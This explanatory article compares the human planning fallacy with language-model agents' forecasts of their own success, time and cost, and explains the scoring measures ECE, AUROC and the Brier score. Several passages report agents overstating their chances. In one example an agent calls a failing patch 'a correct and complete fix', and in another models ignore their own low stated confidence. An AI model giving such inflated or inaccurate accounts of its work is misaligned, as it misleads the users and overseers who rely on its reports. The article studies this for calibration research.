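# The planning fallacy and language-model agents' forecasts of their own success

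## What a self-forecast is and how it is scored

A self-forecast is a person's or AI agent's prediction of whether they will complete a task, how long it will take them, or how much it will cost. Psychologists have long studied such predictions in people. Their best-known finding is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer. Language models now carry out long tasks by themselves, and researchers have begun to ask them for the same kind of prediction. The models' predictions are often wrong too, though not always in the same direction as people's.

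*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who wants an AI agent to fix an error in a login service. Before any code is written, the forecast of success is 72%, because the issue is clear and the error message points straight at the fault. The forecast rises to 78% midway through the work and to 92% once the patch is finished, with the comment that this is "a correct and complete fix", but the patch fails.

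One failure after a forecast of 72% proves little, since about 28 of every 100 tasks given that forecast should fail. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts and a way to score them, and the choice of score matters a good deal.

### Agents, runs and tokens

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser and reading the results before it takes the next step. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and runs the steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "agent" for the harness and the model together, which is useful because the same model can behave differently in different harnesses. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to work for set lengths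 of time. It came within 5% of the requested time in 61% of its runs in Codex, but in only 27% of its runs in Claude Code.

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at the same task in the next, because the model's output varies. If an agent completes a task in half of its runs, the ideal forecast for each run is 50%, whether or not that run succeeds. Success depends on the end result, not on what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent that reports a booking has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. For coding tasks, automatic tests usually determine success.

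Models read and write text in units called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Customers pay by the token, including for the reasoning tokens that some models generate before their visible answer. The length of a request doesn't show how much the model will write, so the cost of a run is also something to forecast.

### What an agent can forecast, and when

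The engineer's 72% was a forecast of success. An agent can also forecast its own running time, or how many tokens and tool calls it will use. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models to forecast their running time. Success is yes or no, so the forecast is a probability. Time and tokens are amounts, so the natural measure of error is a ratio. For a five-minute run, forecasts of ten minutes and two and a half minutes are both off by a factor of two. Forecasting running time is a separate skill from working for a requested period or estimating afterwards how long a run took, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko test all three separately.

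A forecast of success can come in advance, mid-run, or after the fact, when the work is finished but nobody has yet checked it. Kaddour and colleagues cover all of these moments with one expression, which in plain words is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{what the agent knows at that moment})$$

where the bar means "given". In advance, the agent knows the task description and perhaps the contents of the files. Mid-run it also has the steps so far and their results, and after the fact it has the finished work. The right answer changes along with the information, so there is nothing inconsistent in a forecast that goes from 72% to 78% to 92%. (Whether it ought to have gone up in this case is another matter.) Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that a mid-run forecast should concern the eventual result of the run, and not the correctness of the current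 step. A long task usually has many valid routes, so "was this step right?" often has no definite answer.

An agent can use a self-forecast to decide whether to take a job. Suppose a job pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. With a 72% chance of success, the expected gain is 44 cents. If the true chance is 35%, the agent should expect to lose 30 cents, and should decline the job or pass it to someone else. This example supports the view that good plans depend on good self-forecasts. However, an agent with a very poor idea of its own abilities could still do well where attempts take few resources and tests catch the failures, because it could try things and look at the results. Whether an agent needs accurate self-forecasts to plan well is therefore an open question that should be tested by experiment.

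Forecasting whether one will succeed is different from forecasting how one will behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied forecasts of behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves*. For instance, they asked models how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, then measured how often they did. Across nine such evaluations, the models' predictions from a description of the situation correlated at 0.04 with their behaviour (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave about the same correlation, 0.28. The predictions seem to reflect a rough theory of AI assistants, with little knowledge specific to the model making them.

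This need not make them poor judges of their own success. An agent can recognize that a bug is easy without knowing which file it will open first. In the one evaluation of the nine that measured capability, a model's results had a correlation of 0.83 with the average result of the other models, so tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for all of them. A good forecast of success may therefore depend more on an agent's knowledge of tasks than on its knowledge of itself. Self-forecasts, as the term is used here, are about success, time and resources, and the evidence about planning concerns these too.

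### Asking for a number

Researchers usually get a forecast by asking the model for one. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, showed models a Python programming problem, told them not to solve it, warned that a later failure would have serious consequences, and asked only for their percentage chance of success. Separately, they had the same model write the code and ran tests to see whether it worked. For models that reason privately before answering, they set the reasoning allowance to zero so that the model couldn't solve the problem before making its forecast. On longer repair tasks, they asked again after every tool call, telling the agent how many of its 70 calls it had used, and once more after it had submitted its work.

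Kaddour and colleagues instead gave the forecasting to a second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work. The second agent could read the files but could not edit them or run anything. This let them vary what the forecaster knew while keeping the model the same. Their numbers are self-forecasts in a slightly loose sense, since one copy of the model is judging another.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by looking at the probability it assigns to its answer, by sampling many answers and seeing how far they agree, or by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models that forecast world events, and the probes were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. These methods are harder to apply to agents. Probes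 require access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have, and a run of fifty steps has no single answer whose probability can be checked.

Most of the evidence consists of numbers that models state when asked, and these may not be the quantities that guide the models' choices. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later choose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. On this account, a 90% rating is better read as a sign that the model will stand by its answer than as a 90% chance that the answer is correct.

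A model's stated confidence can also fail to match its behaviour. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. At the highest penalty, answering is worthwhile only when a model is more than 99% sure. The models still answered nearly every question, even GPT-5-nano, whose stated confidence averaged about 51% on a set of very hard exam questions. Confidence can nonetheless influence behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity linked to confidence in one model, and it declined to answer more or less often accordingly. They conclude that stated confidence and answer probabilities each capture only part of the model's internal confidence. Both experiments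 used single questions. Barkan and colleagues tested a setting closer to an agent's work, in which models accepted or declined paid coding jobs, and found that the models' decisions did fit their stated forecasts.

### Scoring the forecasts

Three imaginary agents attempt the same ten tasks, and each completes the same five. Agent A forecasts a 90% chance of success on every task. Agent B forecasts 90% on the tasks it goes on to complete and 70% on those it fails. Agent C always forecasts 50%.

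The simplest measure is overconfidence, which is the average forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points. A's forecasts average 90% and its success rate is 50%, so its overconfidence is 40 points. B's is 30 points and C's is zero. But zero overconfidence doesn't mean the individual forecasts are accurate. An agent that succeeded half the time, and forecast 90% on every failure and 10% on every success, would also have zero overconfidence.

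Calibration is a stricter test. An agent is well calibrated if, of the tasks to which it gives 70%, it completes about 70%, and likewise for every other figure. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far an agent falls short of this. It sorts the forecasts into groups of similar size, often ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and takes the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group. It then averages the gaps, counting each group by its number of forecasts:

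$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{average forecast}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number. Agent A has one group with a gap of 0.40, so its ECE is 0.40. Agent B has a gap of 0.10 on its successes, where it was too cautious, and 0.70 on its failures. These average to 0.40, so its ECE is the same as Agent A's. Agent C's ECE is zero.

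Discrimination is the ability to tell future successes from future failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agent B always gives its successes higher forecasts than its failures, so it scores 1. A and C each give all their tasks a single forecast, so they score 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model that inflates all its forecasts by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes.

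The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Agent A scores $0.1^2 = 0.01$ on each success and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ on each failure, an average of 0.41. B scores 0.01 and 0.49, an average of 0.25, and C scores 0.25 every time. An advantage of the Brier score is that it rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the agent's forecast is $c$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, which is lowest, and so best, when $c = p$.

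| Agent | Forecast on successes | Forecast on failures | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 30 points | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A and B have the same ECE, A and C the same AUROC, and B and C the same Brier score, but a user would use the three agents very differently. A user who knew B's record could assign it only the tasks it rates above 80%, and it would succeed at all of them. A user who took B's forecasts at face value would also assign it five tasks that it rates at 70% but would fail. C's forecasts don't help in choosing between tasks, but they correctly imply that about five of the ten will succeed, which is what a user needs to know to set a budget.

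B and C tie on the Brier score because of how the score is built. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the success rate, and is 0.25 for all three agents here. Poor calibration raises the score, and resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, lowers it. B's poor calibration adds 0.25 and its perfect separation subtracts 0.25, while both terms are zero for C. B's fault is easier to fix. Subtracting 30 percentage points from each of its forecasts lowers its Brier score to 0.16, but no such adjustment would make C's forecasts distinguish one task from another.

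Real models show the same split. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with a reward for good calibration. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted its forecasts among a few habitual confidence values, without learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which amounts to moving from agent A towards agent C. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex's advance forecasts had a better AUROC than its bug-hunting reviews of the finished patch (0.62 against 0.55), but a worse ECE (0.35 against 0.30). With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so small differences in AUROC deserve little weight.

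Mid-run forecasts can also score well without any insight into how a particular attempt is going. When the steps of all runs are pooled, a forecast can rank them well because some tasks are easier than others, or because a run is near its end. Hathidara checked this in three simulated environments by predicting success from only the step number and the length of the output. This predictor reached an AUROC of between 0.79 and 0.86, and it matched or beat the agent's own trained confidence in two of the three environments. A fairer test compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, taken at the same step.

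## How people underestimate the time their own tasks take

Scientists and writers often underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing many schedules. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They wrote the paper as a report for the US Defense Department's research agency and republished it in 1979, the date later work usually gives. They thought wishful thinking explained some cases, but noted that people often make the error even when they are penalized for underestimating.

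The planning fallacy originally meant underestimating a project's time and cost. In 2003 Lovallo and Kahneman widened the term in *Delusions of Success*, an article for business executives, to include underestimating risks and overestimating benefits. An AI agent that overrates its chance of success fits only the wider definition, because it underestimates the risk of failure. Most of the experiments on people are about time.

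The planning fallacy is underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks ran late. Someone who takes twice as long as expected to build their first boat hasn't committed it, because they had no such record to learn from. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, give the example of academics who carry home a full briefcase on Fridays, intending to finish everything in it, although they have never got past the first job or two on earlier weekends. In a classroom survey by the same psychologists, students reported finishing about two thirds of their past projects later than expected.

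The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes an example from the psychologists' later work. Japanese students expected to finish a piece of work ten days before its deadline but finished it one day before. When asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before the deadline.

### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky explained the error by distinguishing two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how well novels usually sell. Psychologists now say that a forecaster who works from the details of the present plan takes the inside view, while one who asks how long such projects usually last takes the outside view.

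The inside view tends to produce forecasts that are too short. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds, along with much else. Each problem is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time can reasonably dismiss every one. But if there are ten independent problems, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

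People do this sum poorly by intuition. Adding a margin for delays rarely fixes the forecast, because people adjust their original figure too little. The outside view avoids the problem because the durations of past projects already include delays from events such as strikes and storms, so the forecaster doesn't need to guess what will go wrong this time.

A forecast based on past cases needs a suitable set of them. For a new book, this could be the author's other books, books on the same topic, or all hardback novels. A broad set gives better statistics, but its members may have little in common with the new book. Some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, have almost no past cases to draw on. The wording of a question also affects whether people think of past cases at all. A planner asked what a new product will cost is likely to add up the costs of its parts, while one asked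 by what percentage it will exceed its budget will more easily think of past overruns. Kahneman and Tversky offered such advice as suggestions that nobody had yet tested systematically.

### Students' forecasts and finishing dates

Buehler and colleagues found little earlier psychological research on the subject and ran five studies. In four of them, students predicted when they would finish a real task, and the psychologists later found out when they had finished it.

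| Task | Average forecast | Average actual time | Finished by forecast date | Average stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% | not asked |
| School projects, any kind | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37.1% | 74.1% |
| Tasks outside school | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| School projects, thinking aloud | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 43.6% | 83.5% |
| Computer tutorial, no prompting | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29.3% | not reported |

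The 37 thesis students were in their final semester and close to finishing. Besides a best estimate, they predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as it possibly could (27.4 days away on average) and if everything went as poorly as it possibly could (48.6 days). The best estimate was much closer to the ideal case than to the worst case. Fewer than half the students finished even by their worst-case date. They took 55.5 days on average, but that figure leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted when the records stopped two semesters later, so the true average was higher.

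Students who forecast a later date still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and actual times. In the terms used for scoring agents, the students' forecasts were fairly good for ranking them by finishing time but had a large bias. Many students finished within five or ten days of their forecast and some finished very late, but almost none finished much earlier than forecast.

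The study of everyday tasks covered school projects, such as essays and lab reports, and other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment. The students also said how certain they were of finishing on time, so their answers can be compared directly with agents' forecasts of success. For school projects they were 74% certain on average but met their forecasts 37% of the time, which made them overconfident by 37 percentage points. The gap was 27 points for other tasks and 40 points for students who thought aloud. Certainty was only weakly related to who finished on time. *Planning Fallacy* also reports a study in which students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. 13% finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third.

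About 81% of the 62 students whose school projects had deadlines still met them. On average, the work was due in 12.9 days, and the students expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their forecasts did so only weakly (0.23). They seem to have underestimated how much of the work they would leave until it was nearly due.

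### How the past drops out of the forecast

Buehler and colleagues propose that people underestimate how long their tasks will take because they imagine how the work will go, leave out most of what could delay it, and treat past delays as exceptions that don't apply this time.

To observe the first two steps, they asked 78 students to sit alone and say every thought into a tape recorder while forecasting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing the rest on Wednesday. Only 3% were about possible problems. 7% were about past projects, and most of those thoughts were about projects that had gone well.

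*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reviews research that gives some support to this picture. Asking people for a detailed, concrete plan can make their forecasts even more optimistic, as one would expect if the plan itself is a source of the error. Asking them to think about obstacles led them to predict later finish times in some experiments but made no difference in others, so forgetting about obstacles is probably not the whole problem. People who want to finish soon may think of an obstacle and then decide that it won't matter.

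People also tend to explain their own past delays in ways that make them seem irrelevant to the next forecast. After making their forecasts, the students in the think-aloud study explained one occasion when they had finished later than expected and one when a friend had. Four assistants rated the explanations on seven-point scales. The students gave more temporary causes for their own delays than for their friends' (4.7 against 3.8), and causes more specific to the one project (4.2 against 3.6). They also put somewhat more blame on outside circumstances, but that difference could be due to chance. For example, someone who blames last weekend's delay on a visit from the in-laws may see it as irrelevant to this weekend, when the in-laws are away.

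However, the students chose which delays to describe and may have chosen ones that really were unusual. In a later study, all the students explained why they had or had not finished the same computer assignment on time. Again, those who were late gave more temporary and specific reasons than those who were punctual. But people with unpredictable lives may be late more often, so the late students may have been right about why they were late.

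The think-aloud results may also leave out some of what shaped the forecasts. The students rarely mentioned their deadlines, yet their forecasts closely followed those deadlines (a correlation of 0.87). If a deadline can influence a forecast without being mentioned, so can a memory of past projects. The few students who did mention the past also did not forecast significantly better than the rest.

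Buehler and colleagues ran a stronger test with the computer assignment by changing what students thought about before they forecast. The assignment was a tutorial of about an hour, which 123 students had to complete within one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group made forecasts without any prompting. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, with instructions to keep this in mind. The third group did the same recall exercise, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern and described a plausible way this could happen.

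Recalling past experience did almost nothing by itself to reduce the students' optimism. Those who only recalled it forecast 5.3 days on average and took 6.3, much like those without prompting. Those who also had to connect it to their current forecast predicted 7.0 days and took about that long, and 60% of them finished on time. Their average bias disappeared because more of them were too pessimistic, which offset those who were still too optimistic. Their forecasts were still off by an average of 1.9 days in one direction or the other, about the same as in the other groups.

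It isn't clear that the students in this last group used their records. On average, the students in the experiment said they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline. At that rate they would have finished after about 5.7 days with the one-week deadline and 12.7 days with the two-week deadline. They took 4.3 and 9.1 days, so the outside view would have been much too pessimistic. An hour's tutorial may be easier to get done than most coursework. The forecasts also had no significant correlation with the students' usual finishing times. Buehler and colleagues accept that the exercise may have worked by making people imagine a slower course of events, whether or not it came from their past.

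### Forecasts for other people

To test whether observers forecast a task differently from the person doing it, Buehler and colleagues recruited 123 more students. Each observer read about one of the 41 students who had forecast their tutorial finishing times without prompting, and predicted when that student would finish. All observers saw the deadline and the student's own forecast. Some also read the student's plans, some the student's account of past finishing times, and some both.

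The students forecast 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, overestimating by slightly more than the students had underestimated. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past when explaining their predictions, compared with 2% of the students. The observers were also several times as likely to mention possible problems. Information about the student's past can't be the only reason for their caution, because observers who saw only the student's optimistic plans still predicted 8.0 days. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the student is working out how to get the tutorial done, while the observer is judging whether the student's forecast is believable.

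Other researchers have not always found this asymmetry. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, count five relevant earlier studies. In two of them, including the tutorial study, people were more optimistic about their own tasks than observers were. In the other three, both groups were equally biased. In one of those three, a 2004 study by Jørgensen of a software project, the people who were going to do the work made more accurate forecasts than outsiders did.

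Roy and colleagues then put students in pairs and tossed a coin to decide who would do a task and who would watch. Half the pairs counted 250 sheets of paper into stacks of ten, and the other half looked for spelling errors in a short story. Both students privately estimated how long the task would take or, in other pairs, how long it had just taken. Counting took a median of 6.8 minutes, and the median estimate was 5 minutes. Checking the story took 3.8 minutes, and the median estimate was 4.1. Both the students doing the task and those watching underestimated the counting time and overestimated the checking time.

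Perhaps the asymmetry depends on what people are forecasting. Wiese and colleagues distinguish the time someone spends working on a task from the date they finish it. The date also depends on interruptions, other commitments and procrastination, and people are more optimistic about it. A student planning a tutorial knows about a free Tuesday afternoon that an observer doesn't, whereas two people looking at the same pile of paper have much the same information. Jørgensen's software project doesn't fit this explanation well, since its finishing date presumably depended on more than the work itself.

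### Faulty memories of past tasks

In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks that took less than two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones. They made the same errors whether they were predicting a task's duration or remembering it.

This similarity supports a rival explanation, which Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005. They argued that people do consult the past when they forecast, but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Few people time themselves, so the mistake goes uncorrected. The two explanations differ on unfamiliar tasks. If people are optimistic because they ignore past experience, they should be at least as optimistic about tasks they have never done. If they are optimistic because they misremember how long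 tasks took, the optimism should weaken or disappear for such tasks. Roy and colleagues note that people often overestimate how long unfamiliar tasks will take, which favours the memory explanation.

Correcting people's memory of how long tasks took can also improve their forecasts. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) reports three experiments in which people received information about actual durations before forecasting, and their forecasts became more accurate in all three. In one experiment, the researchers approached people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades and told them how long a task took others on average. The results show that people can use a correct figure when they have one, but they are weaker evidence about what people do unaided, because a number they have just been given is hard to ignore.

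The memory account has more trouble explaining forecasts of finishing dates. The students in the tutorial experiment remembered finishing most assignments just before the deadline. If anything, a forecast based on that memory would have been too late for the tutorial, yet the students who had only recalled it still forecast too early a date. The account also leaves out the puzzling part of the planning fallacy as Kahneman and Tversky described it, which is that people know their past tasks ran late but don't use that knowledge when they forecast. Someone who misremembers past tasks as quick and forecasts another quick one is reasoning sensibly from a false memory.

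More recent work suggests that people have some of this knowledge but make little use of it. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, asked 322 people in two studies how much earlier or later than forecast they had finished past projects. On average they said slightly later, but knowing this did not make them less optimistic about their current project. In three of four further studies, with 1,425 people in all, a procedure that made participants work from past projects reduced their optimism. Friesdorf's doctoral supervisor was Roger Buehler, so this is a follow-up from the same research group, not an independent check.

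Faulty memory and neglect of past experience may explain different forecasts. The evidence for faulty memory comes mostly from tasks that take minutes, where people have only a vague sense of how long the last one took. The evidence that people ignore past experience is clearest when they predict finishing dates, which are easier to remember. An AI agent doesn't put tasks off, so its running time is all working time. The closer human comparison is therefore the studies of short tasks, in which people sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate the time they need.

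### Wishing to impress and deliberate understatement

People may make some optimistic forecasts to impress others. A student who tells a professor that an essay will take two weeks seems keener than one who says five. Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone reported in 2006 that people who made their forecasts anonymously did not show the optimistic bias. Forecasting in a group may also encourage optimism. The British Psychological Society describes a 2005 study by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin in which people who estimated times together thought more positively, for example about their skill at the task. They may also have wanted to look positive in front of their teammates.

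Buehler and colleagues had considered this possibility in 1994. In their study of everyday tasks, they told some of the students that they would compare the forecasts with what happened, which should discourage boasting. These students were just as optimistic as the others. The students' high certainty also suggests that they believed their forecasts. So does the optimism of the thesis students' worst-case dates, since someone who only wanted to look confident would have no reason to be optimistic about those. This evidence is less direct than a test with anonymous forecasts, but an audience seems more likely to add to the bias than to explain all of it.

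People can also forecast that a task will take less time because they want the result, even when they have nobody to impress. Roy and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald of people filing their taxes. Those who expected a refund predicted that they would finish sooner than those who did not, but they didn't file any earlier.

In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. A more cynical explanation for such underestimates on large public projects is that supporters give low figures because realistic ones might stop a project from being approved. In *Delusions of Success*, a comment on Lovallo and Kahneman's article of the same name, Flyvbjerg (2013) praises their account of over-optimism but argues that they underrate the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts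 to get ventures started. Lovallo and Kahneman did mention pressure within organizations as a cause, alongside errors of judgment. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) include both explanations in their title, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*.

People who deliberately understate their estimates are not committing the planning fallacy, because they don't believe their own figures. Showing them the record of past projects would not help, since they may already know it. The experiments with students show that people can be too optimistic even when they have no funding to win, but not how much of a ten-year delay to an opera house comes from honest error. Overruns can even appear when estimates are right on average, if projects with the lowest estimates tend to win approval.

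Project records don't all show a large bias either. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, compares forecasts with results in two sets of projects. One set shows little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration. Its projects ran slightly over time, by about the same proportion whatever their size. In the other set, the way clients chose contractors and bought the work influenced how projects performed. The size of an overrun therefore seems to depend partly on how an organization runs its projects, as well as on how optimistic the forecasters are.

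## Agents' forecasts of success before they start

Research on people mostly studies their forecasts of when they will finish a task, whereas research on language models began with forecasts of whether a model would answer a question correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to make this forecast before writing an answer.

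### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer thousands of trivia questions, 30 times per question. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the correct forecast for that question was two thirds. They then added a small extra output to the network and trained the model to predict this fraction from the question alone. They had also trained models to state a percentage in words, hoping that a few examples in the prompt would then help on unfamiliar kinds of question, but saw no major gains.

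On new trivia questions, their largest model's forecasts were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. Without training on other tasks, its AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.69 for writing Python functions and 0.62 for school maths word problems. Its forecasts on unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low. Training on a wider range of tasks, still excluding word problems, raised the AUROC for word problems to 0.75 but turned the model's underconfidence on them into overconfidence.

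The forecasts changed sensibly with the information in the prompt. The model forecast an 18% chance that it would correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the forecast rose to 78%.

A model could make good forecasts just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. On questions that only the first model got right, its forecasts averaged 46% and the second model's averaged 41%. On questions that only the second got right, its forecasts averaged 48% and the first model's averaged 41%. The forecasts therefore partly reflected what each model itself knew, but the average gap was only about six percentage points.

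A trivia answer depends mainly on whether the model has learned the fact. An agent's success on a long task also depends on what it finds along the way and whether it notices its mistakes. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent never repairs any, its chance of success is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

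Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time. Its chance of completing the task without an error is about 36%. If it catches and repairs half its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 97.5%, and its chance of success rises to about 60%. A good forecast therefore requires a rough estimate of the number of steps and of how often the agent recovers from errors, but the agent may not be able to tell either from the task description.

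### Forecasts before writing code

Barkan and colleagues studied forecasts about programming rather than trivia. In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families forecast their success on the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each task is to write one function, given a description of what it should do, which libraries it needs and how someone would use it.

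Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, though most Claude models were worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. Overconfidence fell as capability rose among the Claude models, but not among the Llama or GPT models.

The forecasts were too high even though the prompt warned the models about the consequences of failure. Barkan and colleagues included the warning to encourage careful estimates without telling the models to avoid overconfidence. If the warning had any effect, it probably lowered the forecasts, so the models may be more overconfident without it.

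With private reasoning switched off, the models couldn't solve a problem before they forecast, but they also had to write the code without reasoning first. The prompt didn't mention this and asked only about "a single attempt". A model that normally reasons first may therefore have forecast how well it would do with reasoning. This can't explain all the overconfidence, because the older models in the experiment don't reason privately at all. In a later experiment, the prompt did specify that there would be no reasoning, and the models were still overconfident.

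The models' ability to rank tasks may come largely from a general sense of difficulty. All the models in the original group solved 271 of the 1,140 tasks, and none solved 193 others, so every model had the same result on 41% of the tasks. A forecaster who knew only which tasks are hard for language models would do fairly well on those.

Each of these tasks is still a single step, because the model writes one function and can't run it. On longer tasks, forecasts can also discriminate poorly between successes and failures, as GPT-5.2-Codex's advance forecasts did in a study by Kaddour and colleagues.

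### People and models on the same questions

Testing whether models are worse forecasters than people requires giving both the same questions, as *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) did in five studies. Three of the studies asked for a forecast in advance. In one, participants guessed what each of 20 quick sketches showed. In another, they answered 22 questions about popular culture, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The third had 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on data that nobody could look up. After a short practice round with the answers revealed, participants predicted how many they would get right. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each study, and each chatbot repeated the task 30 or 100 times.

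The table gives the average overconfidence of these advance forecasts in percentage points. A negative figure means underconfidence.

| Forecaster | Sketches | Popular culture | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4 | −2 | +8 |
| ChatGPT | +4 | +15 | +21 |
| Gemini | +46 | +22 | +4 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | +7 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | −9 | −1 |

The chatbots were usually more overconfident than people, but they varied widely. Gemini predicted that it would recognize about ten of the 20 sketches, but it recognized only one. A newer version of Gemini was only slightly overconfident about the university questions, while Claude Sonnet was underconfident both times.

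People's average forecasts look more accurate than their individual forecasts were, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. On the popular culture questions, people's forecasts were about right on average, but a typical person's forecast was off by 3.5 questions. Sonnet's forecasts were too low on average, but a typical one was off by only 2.2. Measured by typical error, the chatbots' advance forecasts were more accurate than people's in six of ten comparisons, less accurate in three and about equal in one.

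After each guess, Cash and colleagues also asked people and chatbots how confident they were. These ratings are not advance forecasts, but they show how well people and chatbots could tell their right answers from their wrong ones, measured here by AUROC. On the sketches, people scored 0.79 and ChatGPT 0.76, a difference that could be due to chance. On the popular culture questions, people scored 0.50, no better than guessing, and the chatbots scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

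Across all five studies, the chatbots discriminated better than people in ten of 28 comparisons, equally well in 14 and worse in four. All four worse results appeared when the researchers calculated an AUROC for each person and averaged them. Pooling everyone's answers instead puts people at a disadvantage, because one person's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%. People and chatbots probably discriminated about equally well. The chatbots' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.76, and Barkan and colleagues report similar values for the models on their coding tasks.

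Doing the sketch task made people's estimates of their own scores more accurate, but it helped chatbots less consistently. ChatGPT's estimate rose from 13.2 correct answers before the task to 16.1 afterwards, further from its true average of 12.5.

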